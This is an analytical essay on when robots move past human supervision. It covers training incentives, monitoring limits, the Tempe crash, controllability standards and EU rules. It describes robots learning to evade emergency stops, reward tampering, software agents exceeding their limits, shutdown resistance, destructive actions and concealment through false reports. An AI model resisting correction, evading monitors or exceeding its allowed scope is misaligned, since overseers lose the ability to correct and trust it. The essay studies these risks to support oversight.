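A robot could come to resist correction without acquiring a new goal. A hypothetical laundry robot learns under a reward like RECAP's, losing one point for each step and 1,000 points for a failed attempt, and its developers carelessly count every emergency stop as a failure. If the robot is 200 steps from finishing and there is a 50% chance that someone will stop it immediately, its expected total from that point is the average of −200 and −1,000, or −600.

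Now suppose that the robot can first spend 50 steps carrying the laundry to an empty room, where nobody will stop it. Its expected total would then be −250. The advantage of moving is −50 − 200 + 600, or +350, so training would make the robot more likely to take its work away from people, even though its only goal would still be to fold the laundry. Training could favour this only after the robot had wandered into the empty room at least once, and the developers could prevent it by leaving interrupted attempts out of the training data.

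That last condition may not be much protection. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), a simulated robot arm could tamper with its own reward by staying in a particular area. Random movements were very unlikely to reveal this, but once a target happened to appear in that area, a standard learning algorithm consistently discovered it. The researchers built the loophole on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how common such loopholes are. It doesn't apply directly to robots with frozen parameters, which no longer learn from rewards. It is more relevant to robots that judge their own attempts and keep learning in service.

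The most direct reason to take premise 4 seriously comes from software. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had acted outside the limits people set for them, including against other organisations' computer systems. Similar models now direct robots, as OpenAI's Astra did in HomeBody, so it is reasonable to ask whether robots would also exceed their limits.

Some of a model's behavior in software could carry over to a robot, because connecting a model to a body doesn't retrain it. If the model tends to ignore rules to get around obstacles in software, it might do the same at a closed door. The robot would have less scope to do this, though. HomeBody's model could use only the skills in its library, and a person nearby can see a humanoid walk somewhere it shouldn't go, whereas a software agent can do a great deal before anyone reads the logs.

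A model that directs a robot may also have access to a computer network. It could then misbehave as software agents have, without moving the robot. Limiting the robot's network access would address this risk, which weaker motors would not reduce.

The available robot experiments don't settle whether out-of-scope behaviour carries over from software to robots. HomeBody's two filmed chores didn't test whether the model would break a rule to finish a job. The failures in Butter-Bench look like poor judgement. A useful experiment would give one model a task it could complete only by breaking a clear rule, both in software and through a robot, and compare how often it broke the rule in each. Until someone does this with current models, the claim that such behaviour carries over is a plausible guess.

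### Supervision and physical limits

Wiener's point about speed supports premise 5 for some machines. A driver who reacts too slowly may hit a wall before touching the brake, and a remote supervisor reacts even more slowly. But if a shirt-folding robot starts folding the wrong items, its owner has several minutes to notice. Whether a supervisor can intervene in time depends on how fast the robot can do harm and how obvious its mistake is.

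Engineers can reduce the need for a quick-witted supervisor by limiting a robot's force and speed independently of its policy. Perlo and colleagues list several mathematical tools for verifying a robot's behaviour, including control barrier functions. A simple one could work as follows. Let h be the distance between the robot and the nearest person, minus a safety margin of half a metre. A separate controller then adjusts any command that would make h shrink faster than this:

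maximum closing speed = α × h

With α set at 1 per second, a robot one metre outside the margin can approach it at up to one metre per second, and a robot ten centimetres outside at up to ten centimetres per second. The permitted speed falls to zero at the margin, so in theory the robot never crosses it, whatever its policy has learned.

A limit like this is a strong reply to Matthias's example. The robot dog could gallop across an empty room but would have to slow down near a child. It would still need to detect the child in time and be able to brake as fast as the formula requires, and a child could run into it from behind. The dog's training must also be unable to change the limit. If training could adjust α, a reward for saving time would favour a higher value.

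Physical limits can't prevent harm that requires neither force nor speed. A robot can gently hand someone the wrong medicine, or slowly turn on a gas tap. Engineers can add safeguards, such as a locked medicine cabinet, but only against hazards they have thought of, so premise 3 applies again.

### Which premises are established

Premise 1 is true of robots that keep learning or storing memories, and developers can make it false for the rest. Researchers have established premise 2 through experiments in simulation and on a real robot. Premise 3 is true of any robot that works outside a tightly controlled space. Together, the three premises are enough to show that some behaviour will be unforeseen.

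The evidence supports premise 4 only in its weak form, that training can leave a robot with the wrong rule. Claims that robots will adopt new goals are conjecture. There is a clear mechanism by which robots could come to resist correction, but none of the robot experiments described here demonstrated it. The incidents with software agents make such resistance more credible but don't show that it will happen in robots. Premise 5 can't be settled for robots in general, because supervisors have much less time to respond to a car than to a laundry robot.

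The final conclusion depends less on premise 4 than it appears to. A robot with no aims of its own can still seriously injure someone if it has learned a slightly wrong rule and nobody stops it. Premise 4 is needed for a more alarming conclusion, that people could lose the ability to correct robots. Someone who agrees with Samuel that machines have no will can reject that conclusion and still insist on physical limits and on tests that count how often a robot opens the wrong drawer.

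## What would show that a system has moved past supervision

A robot can have a supervisor on duty, a working stop button and complete logs, and still injure someone before anybody reacts. To judge whether it has moved past supervision, we need to know both what the robot did and what its supervisor could have prevented.

### Kinds of supervision

A person can supervise a robot by approving each action in advance, watching the robot with the power to stop it, or reviewing records afterwards.

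Approval gives the most control but takes the most time. Figure's humanoid performed 61 actions in its four-minute dishwasher run, about one every four seconds. If a person needed four seconds to check each action, the job would take twice as long. Nobody could approve the 200 sets of joint targets that the robot computes every second, so a person can realistically approve only larger steps, such as "pick up the cup", without knowing how hard the hand will squeeze.

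Monitoring lets the robot work at full speed, but the supervisor has to spot the problem. Later review can only prevent harm from happening again, so it suits mistakes that do little damage each time, such as a cleaning robot scuffing the same door frame every day.

Supervision can be nominal, meaning a supervisor exists on paper but couldn't prevent harm in practice. It is effective when someone can notice a problem, understand it and stop the system before harm occurs. Suppose a worker approves 900 robot actions an hour and hasn't rejected one for a month. The robot may be very good, or the worker may have stopped reading the requests, and the approval records look the same in both cases.

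A company could test whether a worker is still supervising a robot by adding some wrong actions to the queue the worker reviews, while preventing the robot from carrying them out, and counting how many the worker rejects. The test needs a fair number of trials because, by the 3/n rule, a worker who catches 20 planted errors out of 20 might still miss up to about 15% of such errors.

### The timing condition

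Monitoring is effective only if it is fast enough:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time to harm

The time to stop includes any delay in sending the command and the time the machine takes to reach a safe position.

Suppose a laundry robot leaves a hot iron face down on a shirt, which will scorch after 20 seconds. Its owner, sitting nearby, notices after six seconds, takes three to decide what to do and two to press a button, and the robot takes two more to lift the iron. The total is 13 seconds, so she saves the shirt. The button must make the robot lift the iron, because an emergency stop that only froze the arm would leave the iron on the shirt.

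Now suppose the owner works in another room and looks in every five minutes. The steps after she notices a mistake still take seven seconds, so she must look in within 13 seconds of the mistake. The chance of that is about 4%, so her supervision is now almost entirely nominal, even though the robot and the button haven't changed.

A commercial laundry might have one supervisor watching 40 of these robots on screens. At two seconds per screen, a full round takes 80 seconds, and the supervisor has about a 16% chance of reaching the right screen in time. Even with perfect concentration, the supervisor could reliably protect only six robots.

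An alarm greatly improves the odds. Suppose it sounds one second after any mistake, the supervisor needs nine seconds to find the right screen, decide and press the button, and lifting the iron takes two more, for a total of 12 seconds. If each robot sets off one alarm an hour at random, the supervisor will usually be free, and in a standard queueing model the delay is long enough to scorch the shirt in only about 1.6% of cases. But false alarms take up time too, and at one alarm per robot every six minutes, the supervisor would have no free time.

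The arrangement also fails if all 40 robots make the same mistake at once, perhaps after a faulty update. The supervisor rescues the first shirt after 12 seconds but doesn't reach the second until 21 seconds, after it has scorched. A single button that makes every robot lift its iron would save all 40 shirts. Fan-out wouldn't reveal this weakness, because it doesn't measure how many robots one person can stop in time.

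### Why people are poor monitors

These examples assume that the supervisor pays attention. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, explains why that is a poor assumption. Engineers at these plants automated a task because they thought people did it unreliably, and then asked people to watch the automation for failures.

She cited experiments showing that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep paying attention to a display on which little happens. Rare faults therefore need an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

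Even an alert operator may be unable to check the machine's decisions. If a computer decides faster than a person and uses more information, the person can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Skills also fade without practice, so an operator who takes over after months of watching may be clumsy at the controls just when the situation requires unusual skill.

Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A remote assistant who first sees a robotaxi's surroundings when called to help has had no such preparation.

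Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a humanoid's balance controller might shift weight to the other leg to make up for a weakening knee motor, so the robot would look normal until it fell. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously". She also thought that failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers who can't provide one shouldn't build the system if the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

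Her paper draws on other people's studies and contains no robot experiments, but the job she described is common wherever people oversee automation. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and video, in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

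| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The driving system detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discards her earlier positions at each change |
| 1.2 | It recognises that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
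| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer away |

Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake hard. The company relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and begin responding, but this operator had about one. Nineteen minutes earlier, she had taken control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging. If she had taken that long again, even a warning at the moment the system recognised the emergency would have come too late.

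Her phone streamed a video throughout the trip, and she spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but the case is also relevant to supervision in general, because the NTSB called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people pay too little attention to a system that rarely fails. It cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rarer. Bainbridge's half-hour limit doesn't explain this case well, since the operator's longest look away, 26.5 seconds, came only about 15 minutes after she reached the public road.

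Improving a system can make its supervisor less effective, although the system may still be safer overall. Suppose a robot fails ten times in 1,000 hours and its supervisor misses 20% of the failures, so two go uncaught. If a better policy fails only once in 1,000 hours but the supervisor now misses 80% of failures, an average of 0.8 go uncaught. The robot is safer, but its safety now depends almost entirely on the policy, and the supervisor would catch few of the failures caused by a bad update.

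Uber had also weakened its other protections. Five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointing at the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, so this check, like the monitoring, was nominal. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

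After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and Volvo's automatic braking. It also installed a camera system that alerts an operator who looks away from the road for several seconds. The camera helps the operator notice a problem sooner, while the braking can work even if no one has noticed the problem.

### When a machine is controllable

Supervision depends on the machine's ability to respond as well as the supervisor's attention. The ISO/IEC technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) gives two conditions for controllability. The system must present its state to a controller in a way that allows control, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions.

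The Tempe car met the second condition, because the operator could disengage the driving system by taking the wheel. It did poorly on the first. The tablet in front of her showed the route and the car's movement, and she could have seen the pedestrian by watching the road. But nothing warned her that the system was misinterpreting its sensor data, kept reclassifying an object ahead, or had begun to suppress braking.

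ISO/IEC also require effective control to work as intended, through the right controls and with acceptable side effects. The emergency stop that leaves a hot iron on a shirt would fail this test. The controller doesn't have to be a person, so a separate device that limits a robot's speed could qualify. A system can therefore be controllable without anyone watching it, and ISO/IEC describe controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight.

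The specification defines an "out of control state" as an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions. Possible reasons include interrupted communications, limited resources and security problems. A robot that received a stop command and was able to execute it, but kept going, would not be out of control under this definition, though most people would say it was.

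ISO/IEC also warn that designers may be unable to identify every state of a system that uses deep learning, because they can't determine all its possible outputs in advance. A company could test that its robot stops in 1,000 different situations and still miss one in which it doesn't. If the robot can lose power safely, a switch that cuts power directly to the motors is more dependable, because it works whatever the policy is computing.

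### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where policymakers wanted humans to remain in control but lacked a detailed account of what that meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one that would also cover civilian machines such as self-driving cars. They argue that having a person "in the loop" isn't enough, because that person may lack the information or options to change the outcome, or may be unable to respond properly in the circumstances.

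They propose two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and facts in the situation. They illustrate it with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies well, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Luo and colleagues' cube-stacking robot had a similar fault, because it chose a cube by position instead of colour. In Tempe, the reason to brake was a person in the road, but Uber had not equipped its system to expect pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

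The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably hold them responsible. That person does not have to be at the controls when something goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this to a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive properly when they crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink beforehand.

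This partly addresses Matthias's responsibility gap, because it requires designers to ensure in advance that somebody understands the machine and answers for it. Learning after deployment makes that harder. An engineer who understood a fleet's policy in the morning may not understand the version it is running by the afternoon, but could still understand and answer for a speed limit that no update can alter.

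Meaningful human control can exist without effective supervision. An airbag inflates too quickly for anyone to stop it, but it responds to the fact that matters, a crash, and its engineers understand what it does. Supervision can also be effective when meaningful control is missing. An attentive operator might always stop a robot in time even though nobody understands why it keeps reaching for the wrong object.

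The account is harder to apply than the timing condition because people must decide how reliably a system has to track reasons, and whose reasons count. Two investigators could agree on everything a robot did and still disagree about whether it was under meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system under such control may pursue bad goals if people gave it those goals.

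### Two routes past supervision

A system can move past supervision because people stop supervising it or can't keep up, or because it acts against their instructions. The Tempe crash happened because supervision failed, and nothing in the investigation suggests that the car acted against instructions.

Evidence that supervisors have fallen behind comes mainly from how they work. An investigator would measure how many robots each supervisor watches, how long supervisors take to respond, and how many planted faults they catch. The investigator could then establish that supervision is nominal even if the robots have never had an accident or made a serious mistake.

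Showing that a system acted against an instruction requires evidence that the machine received the instruction and was able to follow it, and that its software then selected an action that defeated the instruction. The incidents with software agents in 2026 are a good reason to look for such evidence in robots. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), a review mainly concerned with software, reports that researchers have also observed resistance to shutdown in advanced AI models.

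A robot can disobey its supervisors at a company that has also stopped watching its robots, and the company would then be slow to notice. Hiring more supervisors can help when each one has 40 screens to watch, but a robot that ignores them may need retraining instead.

### Signs, innocent explanations and records

The table lists behaviour that might suggest a robot has moved past supervision. Each sign can also have ordinary explanations, so an investigator needs records to tell which explanation is correct.

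| Sign | Innocent explanations | Records that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Work outside the approved scope | A mapping fault, a misheard instruction, a hidden operator, or a manager who widened the scope without telling the supervisor | The written scope and its history, location data, instructions received, remote-control sessions |
| Behaviour changed without an approved update | A dirty camera, a worn joint, a fuller memory, an automatic update, or an intruder who replaced the software | A digital fingerprint of the software, saved memory, maintenance and login records |
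| Tasks nobody assigned | An old scheduled job, a request from someone else in the building, a hidden operator, or a staged video | Every instruction with its sender and time, the planner's outputs, network traffic, uncut footage |
| Continuation after a stop command | A lost message, a jammed button, the time needed to stop safely, or an intruder who blocked the command | When the command left the controller, reached the robot and took effect, plus motor commands and a test of the stop circuit |
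| Concealment | Full storage, a crashed recorder, a privacy setting that deletes video, or a person who erased the files | Copies of the logs that neither the robot nor its operator can alter, and raw sensor data to compare with the robot's reports |

A digital fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one parameter in a policy file would almost certainly change the code. If the code still matches the approved version's, the new behaviour must come from something else, such as the robot's memory, its hardware or its surroundings. If it doesn't match, the login and update records should help show who or what replaced the file.

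A robot may also fail to follow an instruction because it no longer has it. When an AI agent's working memory fills up, its software may shorten the older text, and a rule such as "confirm before acting" can be lost. Li and colleagues report real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions and resisted shutdown, with no attacker involved. To recognise this in a robot, an investigator would need both the original instructions and the exact text the model was working from when it acted.

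A robot that keeps moving after a stop command is the easiest sign to break down into steps. If the command never reached the robot, the fault lies in the button or the network. If the command arrived and the software sent the motors a stop signal, but they kept turning, the fault is probably electrical. If the software received the command and then issued new movement commands, the investigator has to find out why, because a careless programmer might have treated "stop" as a short pause.

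The most worrying finding would be that the robot repeatedly obeyed stop commands promptly after finishing a job but kept moving when the job was incomplete. Even this wouldn't prove that it had adopted a new goal, because a reward that penalised interruptions could produce the same behaviour.

Concealment is the hardest sign to establish. A gap in the logs is weak evidence, since recorders often fail in the same accidents they are meant to record. A false report from a robot is stronger evidence, but a model may describe its actions wrongly by mistake. An investigator would need evidence that the system had accurate information and repeatedly produced false reports or removed records in ways that prevented people from correcting the system.

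A robot's explanation of its own behaviour should be checked against records it didn't produce, just as a person's account should. The Tempe operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet moments before the crash, but the NTSB found no such activity in the tablet's data.

### Erbai and the thrashing humanoids

In 2024, a surveillance video from a Shanghai showroom seemed to show several of these signs. A small robot called Erbai asked some larger robots whether they were working overtime. When one replied that it had no home, Erbai invited it home, and a group of robots followed Erbai towards the exit. Deccan Herald's *AI robot kidnaps 12 bots from showroom in China* reported that the video seemed to be a hoax at first, but that the robotics company later confirmed the "kidnapping".

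That confirmation showed only that the larger robots had followed Erbai. The video's creator then explained that she had arranged the test with a Shanghai robotics company and instructed Erbai to carry it out. The company had given Erbai access to the larger robots' operating protocol. In *Video of a robot leading a mass escape stokes laughs and fears*, Feng identified Erbai's maker as Hangzhou Erbai Intelligent Technology and called the reality "less scary than it looks".

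If the creator's account is accurate, a person assigned the task and the larger robots' company agreed to it, so Erbai neither set its own goal nor left its approved scope. The agreement between the companies, the access permissions and Erbai's command log could confirm this. The log could also help show how much of the conversation was scripted. The video alone couldn't settle any of these points.

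The test did point to a real security risk. Robots that accept commands from another robot would presumably also accept them from an intruder who had stolen the same permissions. In this case the robots didn't get out, because the showroom's door wasn't connected to the network and Erbai couldn't open it.

Clips of humanoids flailing their limbs are easy to misread in a similar way. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) describes humanoids that lost control, crashed into barriers, broke at the waist and thrashed about during preparations for two events in August, and attributes these incidents to technical failures. That is plausible, because thrashing doesn't help a robot reach a goal or avoid a person's control, but the entry is an AI-generated summary, not an engineering investigation.

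An engineer with the robots' logs could compare the commands sent to each joint with the movements that followed. If the commands were smooth but the limb jerked, the likely cause would be a motor, a sensor or a damaged joint. If the commands were erratic, the engineer would look at the policy, the balance controller and any remote-control session. An intruder could also have sent the commands, and the network records should help to show this.

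These failures can still make supervision ineffective. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a humanoid that collided with and injured an elderly spectator in Chengdu. If a malfunctioning robot can hit someone within half a second, a supervisor with a stop button will usually be too late. Keeping spectators out of the robot's reach would protect them whether the cause was a loose cable or a badly trained policy.

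## Which autonomy thresholds matter

An autonomy threshold is a stated degree of independence at which the required safeguards, tests or permissions change. In California, for example, a company must meet extra requirements before it tests a vehicle with no driver. Regulators could set similar thresholds for other robots, but some would be much more useful than others.

### What makes a threshold useful

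An autonomy threshold for robots should be observable, come before the harm, change what somebody must do, and be hard to cheat. The legal alcohol limit for drivers works this way. Police can check it with a breath test, and drivers usually cross it before they cause a crash. Crossing it changes what the police can do, and the reading is hard to fake.

Many obvious thresholds fail at least one of these tests. Nobody can observe "full autonomy" until people agree on what it means. A robot injuring someone is a clear threshold, but it comes too late. A rating of L3 on China's scale for humanoids changes nothing unless a regulator, insurer or buyer treats an L3 robot differently from an L2. A limit on interventions per hour is easy to game, because a company can tell its staff to step in less often.

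The table lists six better candidates.

| Threshold | Harm it bears on | How to measure it | Have current systems crossed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No continuous operator | Mistakes that a person at the controls would have corrected | Staffing records and remote-control logs | Yes, including robotaxis and robot vacuum cleaners |
| More robots than a supervisor can stop in time | Many failures at once | Unannounced drills with several simulated faults | Probably, in some fleets |
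| Learning in service without retesting | Harm from a version that nobody has tested | Comparing the running software with the tested version | Yes, in experiments with staff present |
| Changing its own task or approved scope | Actions that nobody authorised or tested | Comparing tasks and locations with a written scope | No clear case in robots |
| Physical self-sufficiency | People losing the ability to stop robots by cutting off supplies | How long the robots would keep running without human labour | No |
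| Lethal force without a human decision | Mistaken or unlawful killing, with nobody clearly responsible | Records of who chose the target, and when | Some weapons can do this, but proof of particular cases is scarce |

### Operators and supervisors

Running without a continuous operator is a fairly easy threshold to observe, and a company crosses it before anything goes wrong. But the threshold is useful only for machines that can do serious damage, since robot vacuum cleaners crossed it long ago without needing permits. A sensible requirement for dangerous machines is that they can reach a safe state without help, as Aurora's trucks do when they pull off the freeway.

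A company could also get around this threshold by keeping an operator who doesn't pay attention. Uber's test car in Tempe had someone behind the wheel, so it would have counted as having an operator even while she was looking at her phone. Camera records showing whether operators are watching the road would be better evidence than a staff rota.

How many robots one supervisor can stop in time depends on how quickly the robots do harm. When all the laundry robots left their hot irons on shirts at once, the supervisor could save only one shirt. If the robots left taps running, and a basin took four minutes to overflow, the same supervisor, taking nine seconds per robot, could save 26 bathrooms. A fixed ratio, such as the one remote operator for every three robotaxis that Chinese regulators long required, is easier to enforce but does not account for this difference.

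A regulator could measure the limit directly by simulating faults on several robots at once, without warning the supervisor, and counting how many the supervisor stops before the deadline. If more robots could plausibly fail together than the supervisor stopped, the company would have to add a button that stops the whole group, make the robots respond to faults by themselves, or run fewer robots.

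Waymo probably crossed this threshold during the San Francisco power cut, when an emergency dispatcher had to wait on hold to get its stopped cars moved. The harm in that case was blocked streets. The number of supervisors hardly affects the risk of collisions, because the car's own software does the braking.

### Learning in service

Of the six thresholds, learning without retesting is the easiest to check by computer. A robot has crossed it when the digital fingerprint of its policy no longer matches that of the tested version, even if its behaviour hasn't visibly changed. The fleets in *Learning While Deploying* and *Learning from Fleet Experience* crossed it repeatedly because they received new policies automatically, but people were watching the robots.

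The fingerprint also has to cover the robot's memory and written instructions, which can change its behaviour while the policy stays frozen.

Small updates can also add up to a large drop in performance. Suppose a developer may skip the retest whenever an update lowers a robot's success rate by less than one percentage point. After 20 such updates, a robot that began at 98% could be close to 78% without triggering a retest. Comparing each new version with the last fully tested one, instead of the one just before it, prevents this.

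Requiring new permission for every update would discourage developers from fixing faults. As a compromise, US medical-device law lets the Food and Drug Administration authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. It can then make those changes without applying again, but a change outside the plan may need a new application.

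A plan for a laundry robot might allow weekly updates to how it grips fabric, but forbid changing its speed limit or adding ironing. It might also require 3,000 test folds without a dangerous error before each release. By the 3/n rule, that would support a dangerous error rate below one in 1,000 folds. At two minutes per fold, ten robots could finish the test in ten hours. That is practical for weekly updates, but not for a fleet that gets a new policy every few minutes. So a regulator that adopted such plans would in effect limit how fast robots may learn in service.

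### Changing the task or scope

People worry most about robots that change their own tasks, but a robot's motives are too hard to observe to serve as a threshold. It is much easier to detect when a robot leaves its written scope, and if it does, it should be stopped and the incident investigated, whatever the cause.

The robot may already have done harm by then, so regulators could draw an earlier line at software that can widen its own scope. Before a sale, inspectors could check whether the robot can add a skill, redraw the boundary of its working area or accept a new type of task without an authorised person's approval. HomeBody's model couldn't add skills to its library during the filmed chores. Voyager, the Minecraft agent, wrote and saved new skills as it went, so a robot built the same way would cross this line.

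The easiest way to game this threshold is to write the scope broadly. A robot approved for "household assistance" could iron, cook or give someone medicine without leaving its scope. A useful scope would list hazardous tasks separately, so permission to fold towels doesn't include permission to use the iron.

### What the EU requires of machines

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will set safety rules for most robots that aren't road vehicles. The original text gave 14 January, but *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French workplace safety organisation EUROGIP, gives the later date. The regulation replaces a directive that assumed each moving machine had a driver or operator responsible for its movement. An EU document on the Austrian Parliament's website gives two further reasons for the revision: software updates can change a machine's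 behaviour after it is sold, and manufacturers may struggle to assess all the risks of machine learning beforehand.

The regulation sets a threshold for operating without a continuous operator. It defines "autonomous mobile machinery" as mobile machinery with a mode in which it maintains its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement. Such a machine must either work inside a protected enclosure or detect nearby people, animals and obstacles, and it must do both if the risk assessment shows both are needed.

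Where relevant, the machine must also have a remote "supervisory function" that alerts a person to dangerous or unforeseen situations. This function may only let the supervisor start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and the machine can't run when the function is off. A remote worker who draws a path around a fallen tree for a farm robot seems to do more than this function permits, so the manufacturer might need a separate remote-control mode.

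The regulation sets no maximum number of machines per supervisor. It does require the supervisor to have "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, and an inspector could argue that nobody has one while watching 40 screens. The machine must perform its safety functions by itself even when it is following remote orders, so the regulation doesn't rely heavily on the supervisor reacting quickly. Designers must also avoid giving operators monitoring work that requires lengthy concentration, which Bainbridge's paper suggests they would do badly.

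The regulation singles out safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. An example might be a system that learns to recognise people and stops a robot arm when someone comes close. An independent body must assess such a system before the manufacturer sells it. It is debatable whether a network counts as "self-evolving" if it stopped learning before it was sold.

A policy that learns to fold shirts falls outside this category if a separate, fixed device keeps people safe. Excluding such policies is a reasonable way to use inspectors' time, but it means the independent body wouldn't examine errors like the drawer robot's.

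Other requirements apply more widely. Manufacturers must include in their risk assessment the hazards they can foresee from the way the machine is intended to evolve. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the limits of its safety functions in a dangerous way, even while it is learning. In the earlier example of a robot that slows down near people, training therefore must not raise the permitted speed to a dangerous level. The machine must collect evidence of changes to its software, and a record of each new version of its safety software must remain available for five years.

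The regulation also nearly bans robots from changing their own scope. The control system of a self-evolving machine must not make it act "beyond its defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at all times. Compliance is hard to prove in advance when nobody can list everything a learned policy might do. Where current technology cannot meet the regulation's objectives, the manufacturer must come as close to them as possible. So a company whose robot acted outside its task could still argue that it had done all that was technically feasible.

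### The AI Act and the 2026 Omnibus

The EU's AI Act is more detailed about supervision. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, resist relying on it too much, and override or stop it. These requirements almost define effective supervision, except that the article sets no time limit for stopping the system.

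The Act doesn't ban learning after release. Article 15 requires developers to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become the data it learns from. Under Article 43, a change that the developer set out in advance and documented in the original assessment doesn't count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment. The US plans for medical devices work in much the same way.

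In July 2026, the European Union changed how this applies to robots through a law called the Digital Omnibus. Manufacturers had faced two sets of rules for AI in machines. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act doesn't apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's rules on human oversight, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

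*AI Omnibus deal*, by the digital-rights network EDRi, criticises the move for pushing AI in machinery towards sectoral rules. EUROGIP says the move reorganises the obligations without eliminating them, but that the result will depend on what the Commission writes. The Commission doesn't have to carry over the Act's treatment of planned changes, because Article 43 isn't on the list of articles it must reflect. Leaving that treatment out would matter to any company hoping to sell a robot that learns in service.

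The Omnibus also delayed the Act's high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, so robots would have had to wait until then even if machinery had not been moved. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation's own rules on stopping, correction and scope will apply.

### Humanoids that fall over

Rules written for stationary machines don't suit humanoids well. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop that works quickly "without creating additional risks", and it also requires that a loss of power not create a hazard. A robot arm bolted to the floor can meet both requirements by freezing, but a humanoid that loses power may drop what it is carrying and fall on someone.

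One solution is to have the humanoid put down its load and crouch before the motors switch off. This delays the stop, and it doesn't help if the battery fails suddenly. Keeping people far enough away that the robot can't fall on them would work in a factory but not in a kitchen.

ISO's established standards for industrial robots mainly concern machines that stay upright without power. In 2025, an ISO group was drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that need active control to keep their balance.

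### Self-sufficiency and developers' safety frameworks

Physical self-sufficiency would matter enormously, but current robots are far from it. It is also a poor trigger for requiring a permit, because it depends on a whole economy, so no single company would reach it by selling a product. By the time anyone could observe it clearly, it might be too late to respond.

Governments could watch for earlier signs, such as how long a fleet would keep running if its human staff stopped work. If a warehouse's robots would stop within a day for lack of repairs, the staff still have much control over them. If the robots would run for a year, the owner should at least have another way to shut them down. A company could make this time look shorter than it is by keeping a few unnecessary manual jobs, so an inspector would need to ask which jobs the robots could take over.

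The companies that build the most capable AI models have written safety frameworks, policies that tie stronger safeguards to dangerous capabilities. The 2025 versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind focused on areas such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI research done by AI. Google DeepMind's also covered harmful manipulation. None of the three set a threshold for a model's ability to control robots. Companies revise these documents often, so a newer version could add one.

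There is a reasonable case for leaving robots out of the frameworks, which are mainly about catastrophes, because one humanoid can't kill thousands of people. A model might take over many robots at once by hacking them, but the cyber thresholds already cover hacking. However, HomeBody showed that a general-purpose model can direct a humanoid without any retraining, and a developer that never tests for this may learn of a dangerous combination only after another company has built it.

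A modest threshold could fill the gap. Once a model can direct a commonly sold robot through household tasks with little adaptation, its developer would test whether the model refuses dangerous instructions and obeys stop commands when controlling that robot. The developer could run most of these tests in simulation. Goemans and colleagues' concept of embodiment gain would help set the threshold, since it concerns what the model can do with a body that it couldn't do without one.

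### Lethal force

The phrase "without a human decision" is ambiguous. Suppose a soldier launches a drone that searches an area for an hour and then attacks a vehicle matching a description. The soldier decided to launch the drone but did not choose that vehicle. A landmine also kills without anyone deciding to kill that particular person. Investigators could make the threshold more precise by recording the time and distance between the last human decision and the strike, and what the person knew about the target. Someone who approved each target after a two-second glance would satisfy a rule that simply required human approval, but would provide only nominal supervision.

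Autonomous weapons have no agreed international definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which sets the US rules, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

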